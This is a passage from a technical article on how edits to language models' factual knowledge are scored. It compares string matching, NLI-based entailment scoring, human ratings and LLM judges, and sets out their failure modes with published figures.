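On the glacier replies, the stricter version does better than SE. Refusals score 0, and the mean of 0.4 matches the true success rate. The stricter version works here because a glacier lies on only one continent, so "Europe" rules out "Antarctica". But many relations allow more than one answer. For the edit that replaces FIFA with the Avengers, postEdit's reply lists the Asian Football Confederation and the Avengers, which doesn't rule out an affiliation with FIFA. The reply therefore scores only 0.5 on the stricter version,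 compared with 1 on SE, although postEdit removed FIFA as the edit required.

SE is therefore fairer to relations with several answers, but it doesn't distinguish between a system that has lost the old fact and a reply that merely leaves it out. An edited system that replied only "the Avengers" would score 1 on SE, even though it might still name FIFA when asked for a full list. Both versions are as unsuitable as TE for edits that add an answer, such as another sibling for Prince.

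There is also a practical argument for SE's choice, which is that neutral and contradiction are hard to separate consistently. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* reports that human annotators agree much less often on neutral pairs than on pairs with the other two labels. Some training data does not separate the two at all. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) turns a question and a wrong answer into a sentence that the source text does not support, and can label that sentence only as "not entailed" by the text.

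An evaluator who reports both labels for each reply, one for the new fact and one for the old, doesn't have to apply the same rule to every relation. They can require a contradiction of the old fact for continents and birthplaces, and accept a neutral label for affiliations and siblings. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, keep all three labels when they compare generated passages with the new and old facts.

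### When an edit spreads to another subject

Less obviously, SE's out-of-scope formula can reward a wrong reply. Suppose the glacier edit spreads, and the model now places Beardmore Glacier in Europe. TE scores this reply 0 because it contains "Europe" and lacks "Antarctica". SE checks whether the reply entails $t^*$, which is a fact about Howard Glacier. "Beardmore Glacier is in Europe" does not entail "Howard Glacier is in Europe", so if the NLI model judges this correctly, SE gives the entirely wrong reply half a point.

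The published results do not fit that calculation. Song and colleagues trained one version of postEdit without any out-of-scope examples, so it never learned when to leave a reply unchanged. Its out-of-scope SE on CounterFact was 4.7%. A score that low is possible only if the NLI model classified at least 90.6% of the replies as entailing the new fact.

The NLI model may have failed to detect the change of glacier, the code may put the query's own subject into the hypothesis, or postEdit may have inserted the edited fact itself into its replies. The first explanation is plausible even for much newer models. Doan and colleagues tested seven open language models of similar size on pairs of simple sentences. Four scored below 60% when the sentences described different events, so that the right answer was "cannot be determined".

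An evaluator shouldn't rely on an NLI error to detect damage. The better hypothesis for this query is "Beardmore Glacier is in Europe", which combines the query's subject with the edit's new answer. A correct NLI verdict then gives the reply a score of 0.

### Questions and fragments as premises

zsRE's queries are questions, so joining one to the reply gives a premise like "Which constellation is NGC 6604 in? Andromeda." This is an odd premise for an entailment model that learned mostly from statements. A simple CounterFact query is the beginning of a sentence, so joining it to the reply usually gives a normal statement.

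Song and colleagues' results suggest that these odd premises did little harm. In all five cases they print, IKE's reply is only the new answer, so its premises on zsRE should mostly be a question followed by a fragment. IKE still scored 97.7% on SE for simple zsRE queries, so the NLI model labeled the new fact as entailed in at least 95.4% of them. A different NLI model could do worse.

The older remedy is to rewrite the question and answer as one statement. Replacing "who" with a name does not always work. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (2021) gives the example "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?", where the answer belongs at the end. A trained converter placed it correctly. In *I'd rather just go to bed* (2020), which studies indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, rewriting helped only the model trained on MNLI. Models trained on the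 questions themselves learned to use them without rewriting. When testing an edit, the evaluator can often avoid the problem by phrasing the query as an unfinished sentence.

### Negation and shared words

SE's advantage over TE on the glacier replies depends on how the NLI model handles "not Antarctica" and "that is false". Research from 2018 onwards showed that NLI models often used shortcuts, treating a negative word as a sign of contradiction and shared words as a sign of entailment.

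Recent work shows that the shortcuts have weakened but not disappeared. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns that might reveal the label in MNLI. They removed each pattern from a sample of sentence pairs while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. The classifier had been relying on a pattern if its confidence in the associated label fell. BERT, an older relative of ALBERT, relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa on six. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa.

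The negation shortcut they confirmed depends on negative words in the hypothesis. SE's hypotheses are normally affirmative, so it should rarely affect the score. Words shared by the premise and hypothesis are more worrying. In an example from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the premise is that the judge and the president advised the scientist, and the hypothesis is that the scientist advised the judge. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise does not entail it. On HANS, a test set of such pairs where guessing gives 50% accuracy, Ravuru and Srivastava measured 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa.

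This kind of overlap is routine in SE because the query supplies the subject and the relation, and the reply needs to add only one word. "I can't confirm that Howard Glacier is in Europe" contains the whole new fact. A model that relied on the overlap would label this refusal entailment and score it 1, the same error that TE makes. Song and colleagues' ALBERT probably does better, since it is larger than the BERT and RoBERTa models in these tests and was also trained on ANLI's deliberately difficult pairs, but the HANS figures for other models don't show how much better.

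Some newer models handle simple negation well. In Doan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, both general language models that answer from a prompt, had to compare a claim with the one relevant sentence out of three. Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. The sentences were short, and the negation was always "did not", which is easier than "Some say Europe, but that is false".

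Rewording still changes the scores when the text is longer and more natural. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that preserved their meaning, so a sound measure would give the same score before and after. The scores from two NLI-based measures shifted moderately, especially when GPT-4o condensed the summary or restated it with a logically equivalent negation.

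### Long replies

Most NLI training premises are a sentence or two, but a chat model may write several paragraphs. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports problems with both short and long inputs to the RoBERTa counterpart of SE's model. Given one sentence at a time, the model labelled "However, it was not implemented until 1998" as neutral towards a claim about the programming language Plankalkül, because the sentence doesn't show what "it" refers to. Adding the question and the surrounding text supplied the missing name, but the input then often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens, and the model did poorly on claims that drew on several parts of the context.

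A program that hits such a limit usually cuts off the excess text and keeps running. Nie's sample code sets the limit at 256 tokens for the premise and hypothesis together, or roughly 200 English words. If a long reply places Howard Glacier in Europe at the start and back in Antarctica in its final paragraph, an evaluator who copies this code will miss the reversal. Song and colleagues do not state their limit. Most of their replies were short enough that the limit did not matter, but the longest original reply in their CounterFact sample was more than eight times the average length.

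The model's confidence may not indicate that truncation has removed the evidence. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) studied Laya, a classifier that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and reads at most 512 tokens. Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not truncation had removed the evidence. Even when the evidence was within the limit, accuracy fell from 60% when it came first to 38% when 100 tokens of irrelevant office text preceded it. Laya is not an NLI model and the long documents were artificial, so these figures can't be applied directly to SE, but they do show that a model can miss evidence within its token limit.

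Length may have affected Song and colleagues' comparison of editing methods. These are their scores for simple queries, in per cent:

| Method | CounterFact TE | CounterFact SE | zsRE TE | zsRE SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 94.2 | 93.2 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
| SERAC | 95.4 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 97.6 |
| postEdit | 96.8 | 92.5 | 98.4 | 96.2 |

On CounterFact, postEdit has the highest TE of the three methods and the lowest SE. It keeps most of the original reply, while IKE tends to give only the answer. The extra text may contain traces of the old fact that a string search misses, in which case the lower SE is correct, or the NLI model may make more mistakes on longer premises. The averages fit both explanations, and only reading the replies on which TE and SE disagree would distinguish them.

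Filtering the training examples may have raised postEdit's SE as well as its TE. Without the filter, postEdit's SE fell by 1.9 points on simple queries and 1.5 on rephrased ones. Song and colleagues take this drop as a sign that filtering improved the training data, but postEdit may also have learned to write replies that this particular NLI model accepts.

For long replies, an evaluator can put the query in front of each sentence and test the sentences one by one. This keeps the premises short and gives the entailment model the context to interpret words like "it". The verdicts must be combined by the same rule for both facts, so if one sentence is enough to show that the reply entails the new fact, one must also be enough for the old fact.

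### Hedges, attributions and the missing threshold

Models often qualify an edited fact, especially when they have just read it in the prompt. "According to the update you gave me, Howard Glacier is in Europe" reports what the user said without endorsing it, so strictly it is neutral towards the new fact, though many people would take it as an answer. A reply like this is good enough for a company that wants its assistant to give the current price, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether the model accepted the fact. The NLI model will assign a label regardless of the purpose, based on what it happened to learn about "according to" from its training pairs.

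There is little evidence on how NLI models treat hedges. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit of an NLI model that grouped short answers by meaning. The grouping was 94% accurate, and most of the errors involved refusals and phrases such as "I am not sure, but…". The model did not classify different expressions of ignorance as equivalent. That mistake would not hurt SE, which only needs refusals to be neutral towards both facts, but it does show that the model was least reliable on refusals and hedges.

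*Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) compares sentences from four language models with reference passages. The NLI model labelled none of GPT-4's 100 sentences as entailed and 38 as contradicted, leaving 62 neutral. The paper attributes the many neutral labels to hedged writing. But a sentence can also be neutral because it adds a detail missing from the reference passage, so the result is weak evidence of hedging.

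Song and colleagues also do not say how they convert the NLI model's three probabilities into the yes or no that SE requires. One common rule picks the most probable label. Another requires the probability of entailment to exceed a fixed threshold. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, set this threshold at 0.5 when they used an NLI model to decide whether a small language model's repeated answers agreed. A hedged reply with probabilities of 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction would pass under the first rule but fail under the second with a threshold of 0.5.

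postEdit's average SE is only 1.36 points above the next best method's on CounterFact and 0.23 points above on zsRE. If 3% of one method's in-scope replies had probabilities like these for the new fact, the choice of rule would change its in-scope SE by 1.5 points. An evaluator should therefore publish the rule and keep the three probabilities for every reply. It is also worth running the NLI model on a few dozen hand-labelled replies, including bare answers, denials, refusals and attributions, before trusting the scores.

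## How well the automatic scores agree with human raters

Invented replies about Howard Glacier can show which errors are possible with TE and SE, but to find out how often those errors occur, people have to judge real replies for themselves. Song and colleagues had human evaluators do this for 300 edited outputs from their test set, 100 each for simple, rephrased and out-of-scope queries.

The evaluators gave each output three ratings. An in-scope reply got an editing rating of 0 if it showed no editing, 0.5 if the edit was partial and the reply kept old knowledge or was illogical, and 1 if the edit was perfect. For out-of-scope replies, they reversed the scale. The retention rating, also 0, 0.5 or 1, measured how well the rest of the reply matched the original. The overall rating ran from 0 to 4. Song and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the human and automatic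 scores, which is 1 if one score rises in a straight line with the other and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Human rating | Automatic score | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | TE | 0.764 |
| Editing | SE | 0.778 |
| Editing | Mean of TE and SE | 0.807 |
| Retention | Retention | 0.926 |
| Overall | Mean of TE and SE | 0.536 |
| Overall | Retention | 0.761 |
| Overall | Mean of editing and retention | 0.839 |

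These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, so anyone citing them should check the 2025 version by Song and colleagues.

Song and colleagues conclude that their scores are valid and that evaluators need both TE and SE, because the mean of the two agrees with human raters better than either alone. The correlations of TE and SE with human ratings differ by only 0.014. With 300 outputs, each correlation has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05, so the data don't show that testing entailment agrees with people better than searching for strings.

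The gain from averaging is also small, which suggests that TE and SE share many of their errors. If the two scores vary equally widely, a correlation of 0.807 for their mean implies that they correlate with each other at about 0.83. If their errors were unrelated, they would correlate at about 0.6 (0.764 × 0.778). Refusals are a likely source of shared error, since both formulas give them 0.5. The rubric doesn't say how to score a refusal, but its phrase "no editing at all" suggests 0.

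Song and colleagues take the correlation of 0.536 with the overall rating to mean that editing scores alone cannot capture human preferences. This low correlation does not mean that people cared little about whether the edit worked. Most methods in the paper edited successfully most of the time, and a score that barely varies can explain little of the variation in the overall rating. Retention varied much more: on simple CounterFact queries, the wording-based retention score was 24% for IKE and 89% for postEdit. If the 300 outputs came from a similar mix of methods, which the paper does not specify, differences in retention would have dominated the overall rating. The relevant figure for judging whether an edit took effect is 0.807.

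### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves open

A correlation of 0.807 means that the automatic score accounts for about 65% (0.807 squared) of the variance in the human editing ratings. Some of the remaining 35% may come from inconsistency among the raters, but Song and colleagues do not report how many raters they had or how often they agreed. If two people rating the same replies would correlate at only 0.85, then 0.807 is an excellent result, but if they would correlate at 0.98, TE and SE are missing a good deal.

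A correlation also does not show which way the errors go. Suppose a rater accepts 50 of 100 replies, and two automatic scores judge the same replies:

| | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies accepted | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong replies accepted | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Reported success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Correlation with the rater | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Both correlations are close to Song and colleagues' figure, but one score overestimates the success rate by ten points and the other underestimates it by ten.

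Pooling different kinds of query can make the agreement look better than it is. For example, a method's edits might work but spread to other subjects, so that a rater accepts 90 of 100 simple replies, 90 of 100 rephrased replies and 10 of 100 out-of-scope replies. Suppose an automatic score accepts the same number of each kind, but its choice of replies is unrelated to the rater's. The correlation is then zero within each kind of query but 0.61 across all 300 replies, because both sets of verdicts are mostly positive for in-scope queries and mostly negative for out-of-scope ones. When Song and colleagues trained postEdit without out-of-scope examples, it behaved much like this hypothetical method.

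Pooling editing methods has the same effect if some are much better than others. A score that doesn't agree with human raters within each group could still rank the groups correctly, but it would be useless for deciding whether a particular reply states the new fact. Song and colleagues relied on TE and SE to make that decision when they filtered postEdit's training examples.

### Articles written by edited models

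Song and colleagues' raters mostly saw short answers, but Rosati and colleagues had people judge whole passages in their Long-form Evaluation of Model Editing (LEME). For each edit, the model writes two articles independently. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, one prompt asks for an article about the Eiffel Tower that covers its city, country, location and architect. The other asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands, that covers its city, country, nearby landmarks and restaurants. The prompts list these properties but don't give their values.

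Rosati and colleagues call such prompts coupled, because the two entities share many properties. To find the related entity, they searched Wikidata for the one with the most links to the subject and the old answer. They built 3,867 pairs of prompts from CounterFact and 3,522 from zsRE. An edit succeeds if the article about the subject treats the new fact as true and the related article does not contradict it. Other facts should change as little as possible, and the articles should not contradict themselves or each other.

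In one of two human evaluations, eight computer science students answered nine questions on a seven-point scale about articles for 12 CounterFact edits. The articles came from an unedited Llama 2 chat model, the same model edited with ROME, and the researchers, who wrote as if the edit were true. The human-written articles scored highest on every quality. The ROME-edited model's articles came close to them on consistency with the edit, but scored below the unedited model's on most other qualities.

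The students often disagreed. Rosati and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Alpha was 0.348, even after they replaced surveys that showed very low agreement or gave only the middle score. Replacing raters who disagree tends to raise alpha, so 0.348 probably overstates how much the students agreed.

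| Survey question | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistency with the edit | 0.55 |
| Consistency with other facts | 0.21 |
| Naturalness | 0.21 |
| Staying on topic | 0.09 |
| Consistency between the two articles | 0.01 |
| Consistency within an article | −0.02 |

The student raters agreed moderately on whether an article reflected the edit but hardly at all on whether it contradicted itself, so ratings like these can't be used to validate an automatic measure of self-contradiction.

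The other exercise worked better. Four of the researchers labelled 726 pairs, each made up of an article and a single claim, by whether the article supported the claim, contradicted it or was neutral. All four labelled the first 186 pairs, with an inter-rater agreement (alpha) of 0.63, and two labelled each of the remaining 540, with an alpha of 0.65. A senior researcher settled the disagreements.

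About 80% of these labels concerned other facts, such as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed. Only about 10% concerned the new fact and 10% the old one, so an alpha of 0.65 is weak evidence of how well people agree on the edit itself. The printed guidelines may also have confused the annotators, because the example of a neutral passage, which does not mention who built the tower, is labeled "contradicts".

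Rosati and colleagues used these labels to test an NLI model much like the one behind SE, with training data from three of the same four collections. It matched the annotators' labels 65% of the time, compared with 41% for always choosing the most common label. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the survey ratings for consistency with the edit. A classifier they trained on their own labels reached 85% on held-out pairs, while GPT-4 reached 69%, or 72% with eight worked examples. The NLI model's errors would affect SE less than the 65% suggests, because SE treats neutral and contradiction the same. But an off-the-shelf NLI model is still less reliable for articles than for one-line answers.

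### Short tests and long articles

Rosati and colleagues also compared LEME with the usual short-form tests, which cover only the next few tokens after a prompt. Because they had too few human ratings for a large comparison, they trained a model on ratings from GPT-4 and the students and used it to rate the articles. Its ratings for consistency with the edit agreed well with the students' ratings, with an alpha of 0.78.

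An article gets a rating of 1 if it shows no sign of the edit and 7 if it fully reflects it. The rank correlations between this rating and the short-form scores were very weak, at 0.10 for success on the direct question, 0.13 for rephrased questions, and 0.17 both for leaving other facts alone and for getting the consequences of the edit right. On CounterFact, the two kinds of test can also give quite different averages for the same method.

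| Method | GPT-J, direct question | GPT-J, article about the subject | Llama 2 chat, direct question | Llama 2 chat, article about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 1.1 | 31% | 5.9 |
| IKE | 92% | 1.4 | 22% | 2.5 |
| MEND | 91% | 1.3 | 49% | 1.6 |
| ROME | 84% | 2.8 | 97% | 5.6 |
| MEMIT | 78% | 1.8 | 98% | 5.5 |

Articles from the unedited models scored an average of 1.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for Llama 2. With GPT-J, IKE succeeded on 92% of direct questions, but its articles barely reflected the edit. With Llama 2, fine-tuning did worse than MEND on direct questions, but its articles reflected the edit best.

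The table shows that success on a direct question is a poor predictor of what the model will write when the fact comes up in a longer text. Some of the articles may never have mentioned the edited property, though, because GPT-J was not trained to follow instructions. The table also does not show that TE and SE give replies the wrong scores, since they differ from the short-form tests and can score an article as easily as a one-word answer.

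Rosati and colleagues read 200 of the lowest-rated cases to see what went wrong. They class two passages differently even though both have a TE score of 0.5. In one, the edited model credits the iPod to Nintendo and, a sentence later, to Apple, which they call an internal contradiction. The other, about the town of Korsele, says that Swedish is widely spoken but that Finnish is most people's main language. They count this as a success that includes both the old and the new fact, since a town can have two languages.

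Other passages state the new fact, and so would pass a test that checks only for it, but they are effectively about a different subject. An edit that gave the French writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace produced an article about a cosplayer of the same name, born in Russia in 1985, while the related article still described a French writer. After an edit that placed Milan in Japan, the article began with Milan but drifted into describing Tokyo.

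GPT-4, edited through its prompt, produced a real example of the kind of denial that TE handles worst. The edited fact was that Florida's Econlockhatchee River flows into the Wadbilliga River, which is in Australia. In its article about the Econlockhatchee, GPT-4 mentioned this claim and called it incorrect. In the related article, it accepted the claim and dismissed the true answer, the St. Johns River, as a misconception. If the St. Johns River is the old answer, TE gives 1 to the quoted passage that rejects the edit and 0.5 to the quoted passage that accepts it.

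### How string matching did in question answering

Question-answering researchers have compared string matching with human judgment on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues had people judge thousands of answers from 2023 chat models. On Natural Questions, containment matched the human verdict for 80% to 85% of the chat models' answers, while a second person agreed with the first on about 96%.

They also report the share of answers that people accepted and the share that containment accepted. Together, these figures are enough to work out both kinds of error. For the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, the human acceptance rate was 17.0 points higher than containment's, and the two disagreed on 17.5% of answers. Wrong rejections therefore exceed wrong acceptances by 17.0 points and add up with them to 17.5, which makes them 17.25% and 0.25% of all answers. The same calculation gives these rates for the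 four chat and completion models:

| Model | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 1% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 version | 24% | 9% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4 version | 22% | 1% |
| Bing Chat | 20% | 8% |

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, containment rejected only 9% to 10% of correct answers, probably because the dataset lists many aliases for each answer. In both datasets, nearly all of containment's errors were wrongly rejected correct answers.

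Exact matching agreed with human raters far less well. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,490 answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two annotators judged every answer without knowing which system wrote it, and a third settled the 202 cases where they disagreed. Exact matching rejected 493 answers that the annotators accepted. About half of these meant the same as a listed answer. Another 21% answered questions that allow many answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the listed answer, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960".

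These errors did not affect all systems equally, and the ranking of the 12 systems under exact matching correlated only weakly with the human ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.23). InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% under exact matching when it received only the question and 33.9% when it also received 64 examples of short answers. The annotators put its accuracy at 71.4% and 75.8%, respectively, so most of the apparent gain from the examples came from the format of the answers. A comparison of editing methods has the same weakness if one edited model answers with a single word and another with a paragraph.

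Flexible patterns worked much better for ranking. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the experiment on an older dataset that specifies each answer as a regular expression, a pattern that can cover several spellings. Pattern matching still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, but it ranked the systems almost exactly as people did, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT.

Accepting wrong answers was more of a problem for graders that compare meanings. The annotators rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave without examples in its prompt, and 47 of these contained claims the annotators could not trace to any source. When used as a grader, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 answers. BEM, a smaller model trained to recognise equivalent answers, accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

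### When the prompt already contains the answer

In ordinary question answering, a containment check seldom marks a wrong reply as correct, because models rarely mention the right answer without giving it as their answer. The same can't be assumed for in-context editing, because the prompt supplies the new answer and a model can repeat it while answering differently.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) involves the same measurement problem, though it did not study knowledge edits. Open models answered a short factual question, a simulated user replied, and the models answered again. In some conversations the user supplied the right answer, and Tran measured how often a model that had been wrong adopted it.

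Tran chose containment with word boundaries as the main scorer in a preregistration, a plan fixed before the experiment. A later preregistration added an LLM judge and set a minimum standard for it. The judge fell short, so containment remained the main scorer, although Tran acknowledges that it wrongly counts the answer "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" as a match for Edward Hopper.

That weakness mattered most for Mistral-7B, which writes long answers. Tran gave this model the right answers to 139 questions it had answered wrongly twice, either as a plain statement or as a retrieved note. Measured by containment, the adoption rate was 72% for the statement and 71% for the note. When a language model read the full replies, the rates were 55% and 25%. Containment therefore overstated success with the note almost threefold and hid a large difference between the two prompts. Tran recommends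 a matcher that rejects negated mentions.

The choice of scorer also affected a decision planned in the study. Tran had decided in advance that a message without an answer would count as able to correct persistent errors if its repair rate reached 15%. For one such message to Llama 3, containment gave a rate of 9.4%. The judge's labels, with a model's reading used wherever judge and matcher disagreed, gave exactly 15%. But by those labels, 9 of the 24 apparent repairs had been correct from the start. When the new labels were also used to choose the starting questions, the rate fell to 10.1%. An evaluator who changes the scorer for answers given after an edit should therefore also use the new scorer to decide which facts the model held before the edit.

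After the experiment, two people labelled whether each reply in a blind sample of 300 endorsed the right answer. They agreed on 253 of the 272 replies with clear labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86. It measures how well the two people agreed with each other, not how well containment agreed with them. It also leaves out the 28 replies without clear labels, which are likely to be the hardest to judge. If those counted as disagreements, raw agreement would fall from 93% to 84%.

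### What a sound validation would report

The most useful result of a validation is a confusion matrix, a table that counts every combination of human verdict and automatic score. Here is an invented one for the TE scores of 100 in-scope replies:

| Human verdict | TE of 1 | TE of 0.5 | TE of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new fact as true | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Does not answer | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Rejects the new fact or gives the old one | 2 | 1 | 5 |

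The mean TE is 0.855, but only 80 of the replies succeeded. Unlike a mean or a correlation, the matrix also shows where the errors are. Ten successful replies lost half a point, and 6 of the 76 replies with full marks were not successful.

Each query type and editing method needs its own matrix, because a score can have different error rates for each. Let $q$ be the share of replies that an automatic check accepts, $f$ the share of failures it wrongly accepts and $m$ the share of successes it wrongly rejects. The true success rate $p$ is then

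$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - m}$$

Suppose an automatic check accepts 80% of the replies from each of two editing methods and wrongly accepts 2% of the failures from each. It wrongly rejects 2% of the successes from the first method, which gives one-word answers, and 15% of those from the second, which writes paragraphs. The true success rates are then about 81% and 94%, but the methods look equally good unless the check's error rates are measured separately for each.

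The error rates need confidence intervals, and the one for wrong acceptances will often be very wide. If an edit works 95% of the time, 100 replies contain only about five failures. If a check wrongly accepts one of those five, its estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 62%. Song and colleagues' 100 replies for each query type would have this problem even if they all came from one method. An evaluator can narrow the interval by labelling more of the likely failures, such as replies with a TE of 0.5 or those on which TE and SE disagree, and then weighting the results to match the full set. The evaluator still needs a random sample of replies with full marks, because some failures score 1 on both. Replies about the same edit may share the same error, so the interval should be calculated using edits, not replies, as the unit.

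At least two people should label each reply without knowing which method produced it, and the evaluator should report their agreement separately for each query type. The raters need explicit rules for refusals, for replies that attribute the new fact to someone else, and for replies that state both facts. Unclear replies should get their own label and still be counted.

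## Graders that already know the old fact

Many recent editing papers use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. The judge takes the question, the new answer as the reference, and the edited model's reply, and returns a verdict. It needs no alias lists or special training. But it has learned facts of its own, and most test edits are false in the real world. To grade the Howard Glacier edit, for example, the judge has to mark "Europe" as correct even though its training data put the glacier in Antarctica.

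### What the prompt asks for

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage editing method and prints the full prompt that GPT-4.1 used to grade it. The judge must first extract exactly one answer from the reply. If the reply marks its answer, for example with a box, the judge takes the last marked answer; otherwise it takes the final conclusive statement. A marked answer of "Paris or London" counts as wrong because it is ambiguous. The judge then compares the extracted answer with the reference, ignoring differences of case, spacing and format, so "20" equals "twenty", and returns A for correct or B for incorrect. In one worked example, the reply gives "London" but then says that this answer is not correct, so the grade is B.

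A judge that followed these rules exactly would grade all five glacier replies correctly. It would give a refusal zero, whereas TE and SE give it half a point.

The prompt's rules also catch replies that hedge to score well. Li and colleagues trained edited models with a reward made of several parts, and tried removing some of the parts. One edit changed the citizenship of the Portuguese football manager Fernando Santos to the United States. A model trained without the reward for clean output answered "United States of America, Portugal". Another, trained without the reward for consistency, gave the United States and then corrected itself to Portugal in the same reply. A check that only searches for the new answer would accept both replies, but the prompt's rules reject them.

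The weak point in the judge's prompt is one of the listed reasons to mark an answer incorrect: "It is factually wrong or contradicts the gold target." If an edit puts Howard Glacier in Europe, the answer "Europe" is factually wrong but matches the gold target. The worked examples don't cover this case, because they all ask for the capital of the United Kingdom and give London as the reference. The prompt has no instruction for handling a false reference.

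A rubric from October 2026 is clearer on this point. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, ask edited models about the consequences of an edit. If an edit moves Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, for instance, the model has to name the official languages of the station's country. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, writes a short rationale and then gives a factuality score from 0 to 5:

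| Score | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clearly reasons from the new fact, with no relapse to the old one |
| 4 | Uses the new fact, with a mild extra error |
| 3 | Mixes the new and old facts, or barely completes the reasoning |
| 2 | Mentions the new fact only in passing, or guesses |
| 1 | Has nothing to do with the question or either fact |
| 0 | Uses the old fact, rejects the new one, or is empty |

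The judge gives the lower score in doubtful cases. Ye and colleagues print one reply, scored 0, that starts from the new fact but then retracts it and answers from the old one. Under the rubric, the score depends on whether the reply reasons from the new fact, not on whether it is true, and answers based on the old fact explicitly get 0. The rubric is less clear about refusals, which could reasonably get either 0 or 1.

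### Swapping the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges follow a reference they have reason to think false. They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), PopQA (questions about people, places and works) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question, they replaced the original answer with a wrong one and had GPT-4o write one reply that agreed with the original and one that agreed with the replacement.

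This gives four pairings of reference and reply for each question. A judge should accept only the two in which they match, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. People checked the swaps and the replies by hand.

A random swap takes another answer of the same general type from the same dataset. Asked for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. A plausible swap uses a reasonable mistake that GPT-5 suggested, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. Lee and colleagues kept only the swaps that conflicted with the judge's own knowledge. They tested 13 judges, using a grading prompt that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark. These are the accuracies of six of them, in per cent, with the original reference and then with the swapped one:

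| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5 → 59.2 | 96.9 → 83.9 | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.3 → 71.1 | 98.3 → 87.3 | 97.8 → 56.7 | 98.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6 → 64.2 | 96.3 → 92.8 | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.5 → 69.7 | 95.7 → 89.9 | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 98.7 → 91.5 | 98.7 → 96.6 | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
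| GPT-5 | 98.4 → 95.7 | 99.5 → 98.3 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

Random swaps did far more damage than plausible ones. Most CounterFact edits are probably closer to plausible swaps, since they replace one continent or language with another. Replacing FIFA with the Avengers is closer to a random swap. The losses were largest on SciQ and generally smallest on PopQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges have especially strong knowledge of settled science, and that PopQA's many "who" questions still make sense with another name as the answer.

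Larger judges were not reliably better. With random swaps on NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5 lost 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 30.4 at 32 billion and 24.2 at 72 billion. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to matter much more. Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points in this test, but its "think" version lost only 7.2. GPT-5, which also reasons first, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Lee and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of current judges, but that seems too broad given their own figures for GPT-5. The failure is serious in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and papers from 2026 still grade edits with GPT-4.1.

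### Rejected successes and accepted failures

An average accuracy hides which mistakes the judge makes. When the reference is swapped, a matching reply corresponds to a successful edit, and a reply with the original answer corresponds to a failed one. On NQ-Open, the judges got these shares right:

| Judge | Successes accepted, random | Successes accepted, plausible | Failures rejected, random | Failures rejected, plausible |
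|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% | 91.8% | 93.9% |
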